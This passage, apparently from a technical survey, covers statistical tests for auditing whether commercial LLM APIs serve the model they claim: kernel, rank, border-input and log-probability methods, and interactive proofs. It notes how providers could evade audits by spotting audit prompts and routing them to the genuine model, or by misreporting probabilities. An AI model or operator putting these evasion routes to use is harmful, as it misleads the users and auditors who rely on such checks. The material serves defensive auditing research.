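In the main experiment, five open models continued Wikipedia passages in five languages. Each test used 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. Gao and colleagues compared each original model with a watermarked version, which favors certain words so that its text can be recognized, and with versions that store each weight in 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a change) was 77.4% across these alterations.

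Two tests from the research on comparing distributions over many outcomes did much worse. One uses essentially the same formula as Chan and colleagues' closeness test, which has the best possible worst-case rate. An answer that appears once in one sample and never in the other adds (1² − 1)/1 = 0 to the total, so the total is zero if no answer repeats. The other test adds up the differences in frequency, which always come to 2 if no answer repeats. In that case, both tests give the same result whether or not the models differ. In a separate comparison on Wikipedia prompts, the exact-match kernel detected 4-bit compression 5% of the time, which is no better than chance, while the Hamming kernel detected it 93% of the time. On programming tasks, where identical answers are probably more common, the exact-match kernel reached 77%.

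The ranking reverses for 16-bit weights. Given enough samples, the other tests detected this change every time, but the Hamming test improved only slowly with more samples. The 16-bit and 32-bit versions evidently differ in ways that barely affect how often each token appears at each position.

Power also depends heavily on the model. The Hamming test always detected 8-bit versions of the two largest models, which have 70 billion parameters each, but it detected the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time. To interpret a pass, an auditor has to measure the test's power for the particular model and change.

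### The audit of 31 services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four of Meta's Llama models at nine commercial providers, covering 31 endpoints (an endpoint is a model as served by one provider). To allow for legitimate differences in precision, they failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. They repeated each test on ten samples and counted a difference only if at least half of the tests detected one. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

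Failing the audit showed that a provider's text came from a different distribution, but not why, or whether the answers were worse. The provider might have compressed the model, made an error in the sampling settings or changed something else. The full-precision version of Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of a set of programming problems, while two providers whose versions failed the audit scored 68% and 6%.

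The 20 passes are also weak evidence. When Gao and colleagues ran the same audit on models they had altered themselves, it always detected 4-bit compression. But it detected 8-bit compression in Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time, and never detected it in Llama-3 8B. A provider serving either of these 8-bit models would probably have passed.

### Ranking one response per prompt

The Hamming test needs several responses to each prompt. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one from the audited service, because it compares that response with 100 from the auditor's own copy of the claimed model.

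The feature measures how unlikely the response's tokens are under the claimed model. At each position, the auditor ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable and finds the rank of the token in the response. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. A four-token response with ranks 1, 1, 4 and 2 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39 + 0.69)/4 = 0.52. Zhu and colleagues chose this score from five candidates because it best separated altered models from their originals.

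The auditor then finds where the service's response falls among the 100 reference responses. If its score is higher than 37 of them and ties with none, its position is 0.37. The auditor breaks ties at random. If the service runs the claimed model, this position is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. That is true for every prompt, whether its answers usually score high or low, so the auditor can pool the positions from different prompts. The final step tests whether the n pooled positions are uniform. After sorting them from smallest to largest as r₁ to rₙ, the auditor computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

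1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²,

and rejects if it is too large. The terms in the sum measure how far each position is from where it would be if all n were evenly spaced.

This is consistent with the earlier result that one response per prompt can be useless for identity testing. The model that always gives the same one of the reference's two answers to a prompt can pass the test. If that answer has the higher score for half of the prompts and the lower score for the other half, the positions are still uniform. Zhu and colleagues are relying on real changes to shift the scores in a consistent direction.

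In experiments, the rank test used 100 prompts from real conversations to check simulated services that answered some share of requests with an altered model. Its power, averaged over all shares from none to 100%, was 39%, 64% and 59% for 4-bit versions of three small models. The Hamming test averaged 21%, 63% and 50% with the same number of queries. When the alteration was a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, the rank test averaged 86% to 90%. For 8-bit versions of two of the models, it averaged 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, and for the third it averaged 13%. The Hamming test did little better.

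The choice of feature also determines which trivial differences cause an alarm. On one commercial service, the Hamming test rejected Mistral 7B every time and the rank test rejected it 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out the space at the start of each response. This shifted every later character by one position, so the Hamming kernel, which they applied to characters, found far fewer matches. When they restored the space, the Hamming test's rejection rate fell to 21%. The strings did differ, but an auditor looking for a substituted model would consider the earlier rejections false alarms.

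### Prompts on the border between two answers

An auditor monitoring a service for changes doesn't need a copy of the model, because they can compare the service with its own past behavior. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) does this with B3IT, a method that uses only the first token of each response. It uses prompts for which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are tied, and samples at the lowest temperature the service allows.

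A model turns its token scores into probabilities by dividing them by the temperature T and applying an exponential function. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by g, the leading one has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). If the scores are tied, each token has probability ½ at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises one of the tied scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only to 0.5025, and detecting the change with a 5% chance of each type of error takes about 433,000 samples. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises to 0.99995, so a few samples are enough.

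The same low temperature hides the change if the tokens aren't tied. If the leading token is ahead by 1, the model picks it practically every time at a temperature of 0.001, both before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove that this contrast holds generally for small changes. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to a signal-to-noise ratio, which for two leading tokens is

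p(1 − p) × (change in g)²/T²,

where p is the probability of one of them. If they are tied, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ as the temperature falls, and dividing by T² makes the ratio grow without limit. If one is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero. The theorem covers any number of tied tokens and almost every direction in which the model's weights could change.

Two tokens' scores should almost never tie exactly if they have unlimited precision. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they found to rounding and to small variations in the computation between runs. They call prompts that produce these ties border inputs. To find them, they send each candidate prompt three times and keep it if the first token of the response varies. A prompt with two tied tokens passes this check 75% of the time. They then sample each border input 50 times as a baseline.

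The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in only one of the old and new samples. With three new samples, it raises too many false alarms on a single border input, because an unchanged model with two tied tokens has a 25% chance of giving the same token three times. Chauvin and colleagues instead measure the total variation distance between the old and new token frequencies and average it over five border inputs. Each check therefore uses 15 one-token responses.

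B3IT was tested on altered versions of nine small models. Accuracy here is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, B3IT reached 0.90 for $2.20 a year. A low-temperature version of the Hamming test reached 0.61 at a similar cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year, 30 times as much. B3IT was nearly as accurate as a method that tracks token probabilities directly, and it reached 0.87 on models changed by a single step of additional training.

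Border inputs were common in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one border input for 73% after trying 1,000 prompts, and for up to 78% with a more extensive search. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a newer 14-billion-parameter one. The other seven were not directly confirmed, so the trial doesn't show how often B3IT raises false alarms in practice.

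An alarm from B3IT also doesn't indicate how much the model's behavior has changed. The test's extreme sensitivity helps auditors notice an unannounced update, but new hardware might break a tie just as retraining would. And if the provider was already serving the wrong model when the auditor collected the baseline, B3IT will report no change for as long as the provider keeps serving that model.

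### Testing for a change in meaning

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* proposes a test for auditors who want to detect changes in what a model says but ignore changes in wording. The auditor uses another model to convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The feature is the similarity between two embeddings. The auditor compares the similarities among the original responses with the similarities between original and new responses, then computes a p-value by shuffling the responses. Shuffling the similarities instead would be wrong because each response contributes to many of them, so they are not independent.

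In one experiment, several models answered a medical question after being told to play a role. GPT-4's answers did not change significantly when it played a doctor, a nurse or two other medical roles, but they did when it played a comedian or a reviewer of scientific papers. Smaller models did not show this pattern. For example, Gemma-2 9B's answers changed significantly in three of the four medical roles and in none of the nonmedical ones.

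The same test can compare two models on one prompt. Only two of the models in the experiment gave answers significantly different from GPT-4's. The paper warns that a failure to reject means only that the chosen similarity score shows no detectable shift. That score can miss a change that matters. For example, if an embedding treats "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" as nearly the same sentence, the test will barely register the difference in dose.

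### When a provider replaces only some responses

A provider can save money and lower the risk of detection by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. If that fraction is 10%, every average over responses shifts a tenth as much as under full replacement. MMD is a squared distance, so it falls to a hundredth. The Cramér–von Mises statistic also depends on squared differences. By a rough calculation, both tests need about 100 times as many responses as they need to detect full replacement.

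Looking for individual responses that give the substitute away can be much cheaper. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a is the share of requests that go to the substitute, and t is the chance that one of its responses gives it away, the auditor needs about

ln(1/δ)/(at)

queries to see at least one such response with probability 1 − δ. This is the zero-failure bound again, with a revealing response in place of a harmful one. For a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model, t was 42% on a prompt with highly varied answers. A provider using it for 10% of requests would give itself away within about 72 queries, with 95% probability. On a prompt with less varied answers, t was only 6%, about the same as the false-positive rate.

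The formula assumes that an honest response never looks like the substitute's. If 5% of honest responses did, the auditor would have to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 8.7%. That would take about 490 queries, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real substitution.

*API-TAIL* looks for unusual responses while allowing for honest differences in settings, such as a higher temperature. These differences tend to make all of a service's responses slightly more or less likely under the claimed model, whereas a substitute produces a few responses that remain unlikely at any temperature. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and scores each response by how many standard deviations less likely it is than expected under that model. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero over the whole batch, which removes the shared shift,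 and counts the responses that still score above 3. In the main tests, a service failed if it had more than five to eight such responses in 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

At that sample size, the Hamming and rank tests never detected a 10% substitution once their thresholds were high enough to accept the same range of honest settings. *API-TAIL*, written by company researchers, used its own versions of both tests, and its main comparison gave the Hamming test only two responses per prompt. But the Hamming test also detected nothing in a separate check with ten per prompt, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. Zhu and colleagues got better results, but for a service that uses exactly the same settings as the reference.

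*API-TAIL* often misses a substitute that closely resembles the claimed model. When responses were short and the previous release of the same Qwen model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it 33% of the time with 200 queries and 62% with 400. For longer responses from one version of that release, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 queries and a quarter of requests rerouted. A service running the right model failed the test up to 99% of the time when it openly added its own instructions to every request.

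A verdict of "different" also does not show what share of the traffic the provider reroutes. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates that share.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it detects well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Samples from a reference, and about 10 responses to each of 25 prompts | 4-bit versions of many models, and different models | Changes in how tokens combine, and some 8-bit versions |
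| Zhu and colleagues | The claimed model's weights, and one response to each of 100 prompts | Hidden instructions and different models | 8-bit versions, and changes that leave the ranks uniform |
| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights, and one response to each of 200 prompts | A dissimilar model answering 10% of requests | A close relative of the claimed model |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Earlier responses from the same service, and 15 tokens per check | Small changes to the weights | A wrong model that was there from the start |
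| *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* | Repeated responses to one prompt before and after a change, and an embedding model | Changes in overall meaning | Changes that barely affect the similarity score |

A provider can defeat all of these tests by recognizing the auditor's prompts and sending them to the genuine model. The auditor then sees only the genuine model's responses, which can't reveal what other users receive. Prompts are easier to recognize when the auditor sends the same Wikipedia passage ten times, or a single token at the lowest temperature. Zhu and colleagues' prompts are harder to spot because they come from ordinary conversations and each is sent only once. But a provider who knew the method could use the genuine model for prompts on which the substitute's ranks would look unusual, and Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method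 against such a provider.

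## How much do token probabilities and chosen prefixes help?

Some services report the probability of each token they generate, and some let the user write the beginning of the model's answer. Either kind of access can make it feasible to compare two models' whole answers, which would otherwise take far more samples than anyone could draw. Theorists use the term "evaluation access" for the ability to look up the probability of a chosen outcome.

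### Measuring the distance directly

Let P(x) be the probability that the audited model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the reference model gives it. The total variation distance is the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over all the answers for which P(x) is larger. Taking P(x) out of each term gives

d(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)).

The distance is the average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over answers drawn from the audited model. The auditor can estimate it by sampling answers, looking up both probabilities for each one, and averaging the results. In the earlier example, one model refuses, answers partly and complies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A refusal from the first model contributes 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2, and its other answers contribute 0. Half of its answers are refusals, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

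Importance sampling uses a similar ratio, but its weights can be enormous, while every term here is between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then says that the average of n terms misses the true distance by γ or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nγ²). Keeping this below δ takes

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2γ²).

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, 738 answers are enough. The formula doesn't include k, the number of possible outcomes, so the same number is enough whether the answers are one word or as long as a book.

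Tolerant testing also needs fewer answers. A test that accepts models within 0.05 of the reference and rejects those at least 0.1 away, with a 5% chance of error each way, takes 2,397 answers, while the sample-only test needed 7,942 with just ten categories. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, prove that the number of samples and lookups must still grow as 1/(ε₂ − ε₁)². They build a distribution by tossing a biased coin for each of many groups of outcomes, so that its distance from uniform depends on the coin's bias. Each sample or lookup reveals at most one toss, and estimating the bias takes many tosses.

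Testing only whether the two distributions are identical takes even fewer answers. If the distributions are ε apart, at least a fraction ε of the audited model's answers have P(x) greater than Q(x). The chance that n answers reveal no difference is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n, so 29 answers are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%. But honest deployments differ slightly, so the auditor will usually need the tolerant version.

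The estimator also works with a new prompt for every answer, because the probability of choosing the prompt is the same for both models and cancels. It even detects the earlier model, which always gives the same answer to a prompt where the reference picks between two with equal probability. Every answer from that model contributes ½, since P(x) is 1 and Q(x) is ½.

### What the estimator requires

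The auditor needs both models' probabilities for every token of the answer. The auditor can compute Q(x) from the reference model's weights, but usually depends on the audited service for P(x). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested token probabilities from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Only 164 (23%) returned any, and those covered the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position.

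The probabilities also have to match the settings the service uses to sample. Suppose the service reports probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two tokens at a temperature of 1 but samples at 0.5. It then picks the first token 69% of the time. If the same thing happens at each of 50 positions, the reported probability of the most likely answer is too low by a factor of nearly 1,300. Correcting the figures generally requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so a list of 20 isn't enough.

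Canonne and Rubinfeld show that the estimator tolerates lookups that are wrong by a small factor. If Q(x)/P(x) is off by at most 5%, the estimated distance is off by at most 0.05. But errors in token probabilities multiply. If they all go in the same direction, an error of 0.1% per token grows to about 5% over 50 tokens and 65% over 500.

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led there, and the token probabilities from a single run don't provide that sum. The auditor can instead treat the reasoning and answer as a single output and compare those, but only if the service reveals both.

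Long answers don't require more samples, but the distance usually grows with length. Suppose that at every token the reference chooses between two words with equal probability, while the audited model chooses them with probabilities 0.53 and 0.47. The distance is 0.03 for one token, about 0.17 for 50 tokens and about 0.50 for 500. An auditor therefore has to set the tolerance for a particular answer length.

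All of this assumes the provider reports probabilities honestly. A provider that secretly serves a cheaper model could report the reference model's probabilities for whatever text it returns, and every term in the average would then be zero.

### When only the reference has known probabilities

Often the auditor can look up probabilities for the reference model but has only samples from the other source. Ordinary identity testing already assumes that the auditor knows the reference, so the number of samples still depends on k in the worst case. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) nevertheless presents a practical test for this situation, Anubis, which decides whether a set of computer programs came mostly from a suspected model.

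Anubis first draws as many programs from the suspected model as there are in the collection. It looks up every program's probability under that model and sorts both sets into buckets. One bucket is for probabilities between ½ and 1, the next for those between ¼ and ½, and so on. Two tests follow:

- The global test compares the share of each set that falls in the first bucket, then in the first two, then in the first three, and so on. It rejects if the shares ever differ by more than a threshold.
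- The local test looks inside each bucket and compares how often each program appears in the two sets, using the same formula as Chan and colleagues' closeness test. It rejects if the total is too large.

The local test is needed because two sources can have the same spread of probabilities but favor different programs. It works only if some programs appear more than once. For long answers that never repeat, an auditor has to rely on the global test alone, which would pass the model that always gives the same one of two equally likely answers.

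The researchers tested Anubis on 164 short Python problems, using three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each problem, they mixed programs from the suspected model and another model in various proportions to make collections of 2,000. Anubis had to tell which collections had a higher share of the suspected model's programs. When the shares in two collections differed by at least 70 percentage points, it ranked the pair correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers reported reliability of 80% or more with 1,000 programs. But 70 points is a wide gap, and the experiments don't show whether Anubis could catch a provider that sends 10% of its requests to another model.

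These experiments are better evidence for Anubis than its theorem is. The theorem assumes that two samples from the reference match at most twice as often as they would if all possible outputs were equally likely. No model that writes working code comes close to meeting this condition. Even for references that meet it, the theorem's sample count grows with k.

Anubis also has to account for different token sequences that spell the same text. GPT-2, for example, can produce "a!=b" from three tokens or from four, and the probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences. Computing this sum for a long program would take too long, so Anubis checks for alternatives only in very short stretches and gets a lower bound on the probability. The distance estimator has the same problem when two models divide text into tokens differently. If the auditor's figure for Q(x) is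 too low, the estimated distance tends to be too high.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

An auditor who only wants to know whether a service has changed can learn a lot from a single token. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the list of possible tokens and their reported log probabilities. These values fluctuate between requests, so they average each token's log probability separately over ten earlier requests and ten later ones. Their test statistic is the absolute difference between the two averages, averaged across all the tokens that appeared in the lists. They assess it with a permutation test.

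Log probabilities are sensitive because they reflect changes even in tokens the model almost never picks. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to two in a million, its log probability rises by 0.69, the same as for a rise from 25% to 50%. An auditor who only sampled tokens would need millions of responses to notice the first change. For the same reason, a large value of the statistic doesn't necessarily mean the model behaves very differently.

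The researchers tested the method on 58 altered versions of each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. It reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. It also detected the removal of one in every 1,024 weights, while the Hamming test of Gao and colleagues was equally reliable only when half of the weights were removed. In the table, accuracy means the same as in the B3IT tests, and the costs are again for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

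| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Hamming test | 0.670 | $146 |

The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. B3IT, which doesn't need reported probabilities, costs about 16 times as much.

Log-probability tracking was much less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and makes smaller changes to a model. In one small model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. The method can also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner.

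The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these were in models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, it is unclear how many of the 37 were real changes to a model. In one case, the reported tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably means the provider had altered only how it converts tokens to text.

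Providers can also make this kind of monitoring more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI started requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

### Choosing how the answer begins

If an interface lets the auditor write the first part of an answer, the model's continuations are samples from its distribution over answers that begin that way. This technique, called prefix conditioning, lets the auditor replace one test over an enormous number of whole answers with many small tests of the next token.

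It takes about 3.4 billion whole answers to detect that the 50-token model has been altered to pick one of its two possible last words 60% of the time. An auditor who can choose prefixes can instead draw one answer and, at each of its 50 positions, fix the preceding tokens and redraw the next one about 600 times. These 30,000 draws are enough to find the 60/40 split without knowing where to look, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the change.

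Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty (2018), in *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples*, prove a rule that makes this approach work in general. The distance between two models' answers is at most

Σ (average distance between the two next-token distributions at position i),

where the average is over beginnings drawn from one of the models. If two models' 50-token answers are 0.1 apart, the next-token distributions must therefore differ by at least 0.002 on average at some position. From this rule, Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty derive an identity test that takes roughly L³/ε³ samples for answers of L tokens. For 50 tokens and ε = 0.1, that is about 125 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 5 × 10^129 for identity testing on whole answers. Their test also needs to restrict the next token to a chosen set, such as two particular words.

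An auditor can also use prefixes to estimate probabilities that a service doesn't report. Suppose the auditor wants the probability of a particular string of b bits, each about equally likely to be 0 or 1. For each position, the auditor fixes the preceding bits as the prefix, draws m continuations, and counts how often the next bit matches the string. Each estimate has a relative error of about 1/√m. The product of the b estimates gives the string's probability with a relative error of about √(b/m), because the individual errors partly cancel. Reducing this error to ε takes m = b/ε² draws for each bit, or b²/ε² in all.

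Adar (2026), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, proves that growth of order b²/ε² is enough even when the bits are unbalanced, with the accuracy holding on average over the model's answers. The best earlier method needed roughly b³/ε². Adar also proves that no prefix-based method can improve on b²/ε² by more than a constant factor.

Numbering every token in Llama-3's vocabulary takes 17 bits, so a 50-token answer takes 850 bits. With b = 850 and a relative error ε of 10%, b²/ε² is about 72 million draws for one answer, which is only a rough guide to the scale. Adar's proof that so many draws are necessary covers only strings of at least 4.5 × 10^16 bits and relative errors below about 0.002%, and its constant factor is tiny. The proof shows how the number of draws grows for very long strings but gives no useful minimum for 850 bits.

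Language model interfaces also don't condition on part of a token, so an auditor can't fix the first five bits of a word and ask for the sixth. In practice, the auditor can instead sample whole tokens and count how often the right one comes next. If every token in the answer has probability ½, the same calculation with 50 tokens in place of 850 bits gives 250,000 draws. Unlikely tokens take many more draws per token. Estimating a probability of one in 1,000 to within 10% takes about 100,000 draws for a single token.

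To measure the distance between two models, the auditor can estimate the probabilities of on the order of 1/ε² answers this way and put them into the distance estimator. Adar shows that this takes on the order of b²/ε⁴ draws. With b = 850 bits and ε = 0.1, that is about 7 billion draws, or 84 days at 1,000 draws a second. The audit would be slow and expensive but possible. Closeness testing on sampled answers alone would take about 4 × 10^171 answers from each model.

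Subcube conditioning would help further by letting the auditor fix any set of positions, including later ones, and redraw the rest. *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (Canonne, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that this reduces the number of samples needed to test whether b-bit strings are uniform from 2^(b/2)/ε² to about √b/ε². For the model with 50 two-way choices, the number falls from 3.4 billion to about 700, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

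The method draws a string, keeps a random subset of its bits, redraws the others, and checks whether the redrawn bits lean toward 0 or 1. Suppose a source produces only two strings, 000...0 and 111...1, with equal probability. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but fixing any one bit determines all the others. This method is hard to use in an audit because a language model writes from left to right. It can continue a given beginning, but it has no direct way to draw the first 20 words from the right distribution when the auditor has fixed the last 30.

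### Testing against a weighted automaton

Agarwal and colleagues want to replace a language model with a simpler machine called a weighted automaton. Each move between its states produces a token and has a weight. To find the probability of a text, one multiplies the weights along each path that produces it and adds the products. The paper describes how to build such an automaton from a single-layer transformer, and then how to test whether a black-box model's output matches the automaton's.

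The test sets a cutoff length that the automaton's texts rarely exceed. It rejects the model if too many of the model's texts are longer than the cutoff, and otherwise applies a tolerant identity test to the shorter ones. The number of samples grows as k/log k, almost in proportion to k, the number of possible texts up to the cutoff. With Llama-3's vocabulary and a cutoff of just two tokens, k/log k is about 700 million. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this growth has kept them from trying the method on real models.

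The stated guarantee is also impossible to meet, because the test must accept whenever the distance is below ε and reject whenever it is above ε, with no gap between the two thresholds. Canonne and Rubinfeld's bound implies that the number of samples grows without limit as that gap closes, even for an auditor who can look up exact probabilities.

The tolerant test inside the procedure accepts models within ε/3 and rejects those beyond ε, but the proof uses this gap incorrectly. If a model is at a distance of 0.9ε and its texts never exceed the cutoff, the whole difference lies in the shorter texts. The proof's claim that this difference must be below ε/3 is therefore false, and the inner test may reject the model. For a model beyond ε, the proof shows only that the difference on the shorter texts is more than ε/3, so the inner test may accept the model.

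The auditor could get a weaker but valid guarantee by merging all the texts beyond the cutoff into a single outcome and running the inner test on the result. Agarwal and colleagues measure distance by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. If the automaton exceeds the cutoff with probability below ε/3, merging reduces this distance by less than 2ε/3. The procedure would accept models within ε/3 and reject those beyond 5ε/3.

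The formula for the cutoff needs correcting too. Take an automaton with one state that continues with probability 99% after each token. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a cutoff of one token, but 98% of this automaton's texts are longer than that. The cutoff would have to be 338 tokens for the omitted texts to have a total probability below ε/3.

An auditor who can look up the black-box model's probabilities doesn't need a cutoff. The automaton's probability for any text is easy to compute, so 738 texts of any length would be enough to estimate the total variation distance to within 0.05.

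## Can an auditor use data from a developer it does not trust?

A developer knows far more about its model than an auditor can learn from samples. It can compute the probability of any response and easily draw millions of responses. But it wants to pass the audit, so the auditor can't accept the probabilities or other figures it reports without checking them.

Interactive proofs let an auditor use such help without trusting it. Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, adapted them to distributions. One party, the prover, knows the entire distribution and may lie about it. The other, the verifier, can draw a few samples of its own. In an audit, the developer is the prover and the auditor is the verifier. The procedure has to meet two conditions:

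- **Completeness:** if the distribution has the property, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** if the distribution is at least ε away from having the property, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, whatever the prover says and however much computing power it has.

### A list the auditor can check

Suppose a developer claims that at most half of k conceivable outcomes can ever occur. Chiesa and Gur give a simple way to check this:

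1. The developer sends a list of at most k/2 outcomes, which is supposed to include every outcome that can occur.
2. The auditor draws n samples and accepts if all of them are on the list.

If the claim is true, the complete list always passes. If the distribution is at least ε away from every distribution with so few outcomes, any list the developer sends must omit outcomes with a total probability of at least ε. (Otherwise, moving the missing probability onto the list would produce a distribution that has few enough outcomes and is less than ε away.) Each sample therefore has a probability of at least ε of falling outside the list, and the probability that all n samples are on the list is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%, 29 samples are enough.

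An auditor working alone would need on the order of k/log k samples for k outcomes, or about 72,000 for a million outcomes. Using the developer's data reduces the number of samples but requires a long message, since half a million outcomes at 20 bits each take up 1.25 megabytes.

The number of samples doesn't depend on k, so the same check works for text if the list is short. A developer could list 500 responses that it claims cover nearly everything its model says to a certain prompt. The auditor can then run the zero-failure test, counting any response not on the list as a failure. If 299 sampled responses are all on the list, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of responses fall outside it.

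### Where the developer's help is worthless

A developer can support a claim about any property by sending a description of the whole distribution. The auditor computes whether the described distribution has the property, then tests whether the samples match the description. The second step is identity testing, which takes on the order of √k/ε² samples.

For some properties, no message from the developer can further reduce the number of samples the auditor needs. Only one distribution is uniform, and the auditor already knows it, so the auditor could write the message an honest developer would send. Uniformity testing therefore takes as many samples with the developer's help as without it, up to a constant factor. The same argument applies to a conversation of any length.

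One of the main audit questions is whether a service runs the reference model. Here, too, only one distribution satisfies the claim. If the reference is as hard to test as the uniform distribution, the provider's cooperation does not reduce the number of samples the auditor needs.

Chiesa and Gur also prove a limit for every property when the developer sends a single message. The length of the message in bits, multiplied by the number of samples, must be at least on the order of the number of samples needed without help. This is because an auditor without a developer could try every possible message of b bits on the same samples. There are 2^b such messages, so the auditor would have to repeat the test about b times to make a false acceptance of any of them unlikely. This is a valid test without help and uses about b times as many samples, so that total can't be smaller than the number the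 best unaided test needs. If the best unaided test needs 72,000 samples, an auditor who receives a 1,000-bit message must still draw at least 72, ignoring constants.

### Questions with a hidden answer

The auditor can get around this limit by asking questions whose answers only the auditor knows. Chiesa and Gur illustrate this with an artificial property. The outcomes are numbered from 1 to k, and the developer claims that no two neighboring numbers can both occur. The auditor draws a few samples, adds 1 to each with probability ½, and asks the developer to recover the originals.

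Suppose the auditor sends 58, which is either the original sample or a 57 moved up by one. If the claim is true, only one of 57 and 58 can occur, so the developer can tell whether the auditor moved the number. If both occur equally often, the developer has to guess and is wrong half the time. For a fixed ε, the auditor needs only a constant number of samples, compared with roughly √k when working alone. This reduction depends on the auditor keeping its coin tosses secret. If it has to reveal them, the limit for single messages applies again, with the length of the whole conversation replacing the length of the message.

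Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, used secret coin tosses to check a much broader group of properties. A property is label-invariant if renaming the outcomes never changes whether a distribution has it. Examples are the number of outcomes that can occur, the distance from uniform, and the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. Estimating any of these three without the developer's help takes on the order of k/log k samples. If the auditor and developer send each other one message, the auditor can check the developer's claim about any label-invariant property with roughly √k samples. For a million outcomes, that is 1,000 samples instead of 72,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the three examples, no interactive proof can do much better.

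In *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (2023), the same researchers reduced the honest prover's work to a practical rate of growth. Herman's *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (2024) gives the best known method for the case where the auditor's messages can contain only random bits that the developer sees. That method takes roughly k^(2/3) samples.

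These results help less with language models than the rates suggest. A harm rate isn't label-invariant, because it depends on which responses are harmful. For 50-token answers, √k is also more than 10^127. Stronger access could lower that number. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues let the verifier restrict its draws to chosen sets of outcomes, which reduces the number of samples to a power of log k. For 50-token answers, log₂ k is only about 850.

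### Proving that two models differ

Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, reverse the claim. Their prover wants to show that a distribution is far from a reference. Each round of their protocol has three steps:

1. The auditor secretly tosses a coin and draws one response, from the reference if it lands heads and from the developer's model if it lands tails.
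2. The auditor sends the response to the developer, who says which source it came from.
3. The auditor checks the reply against the coin.

This is the referee's game from the first section, with the developer as the player. A developer using the best strategy is right with probability ½ + ½d, where d is the total variation distance between the two models. If the models are identical, the developer is right half the time, however powerful its computers are. If d is 0.1, an honest developer is right 55% of the time.

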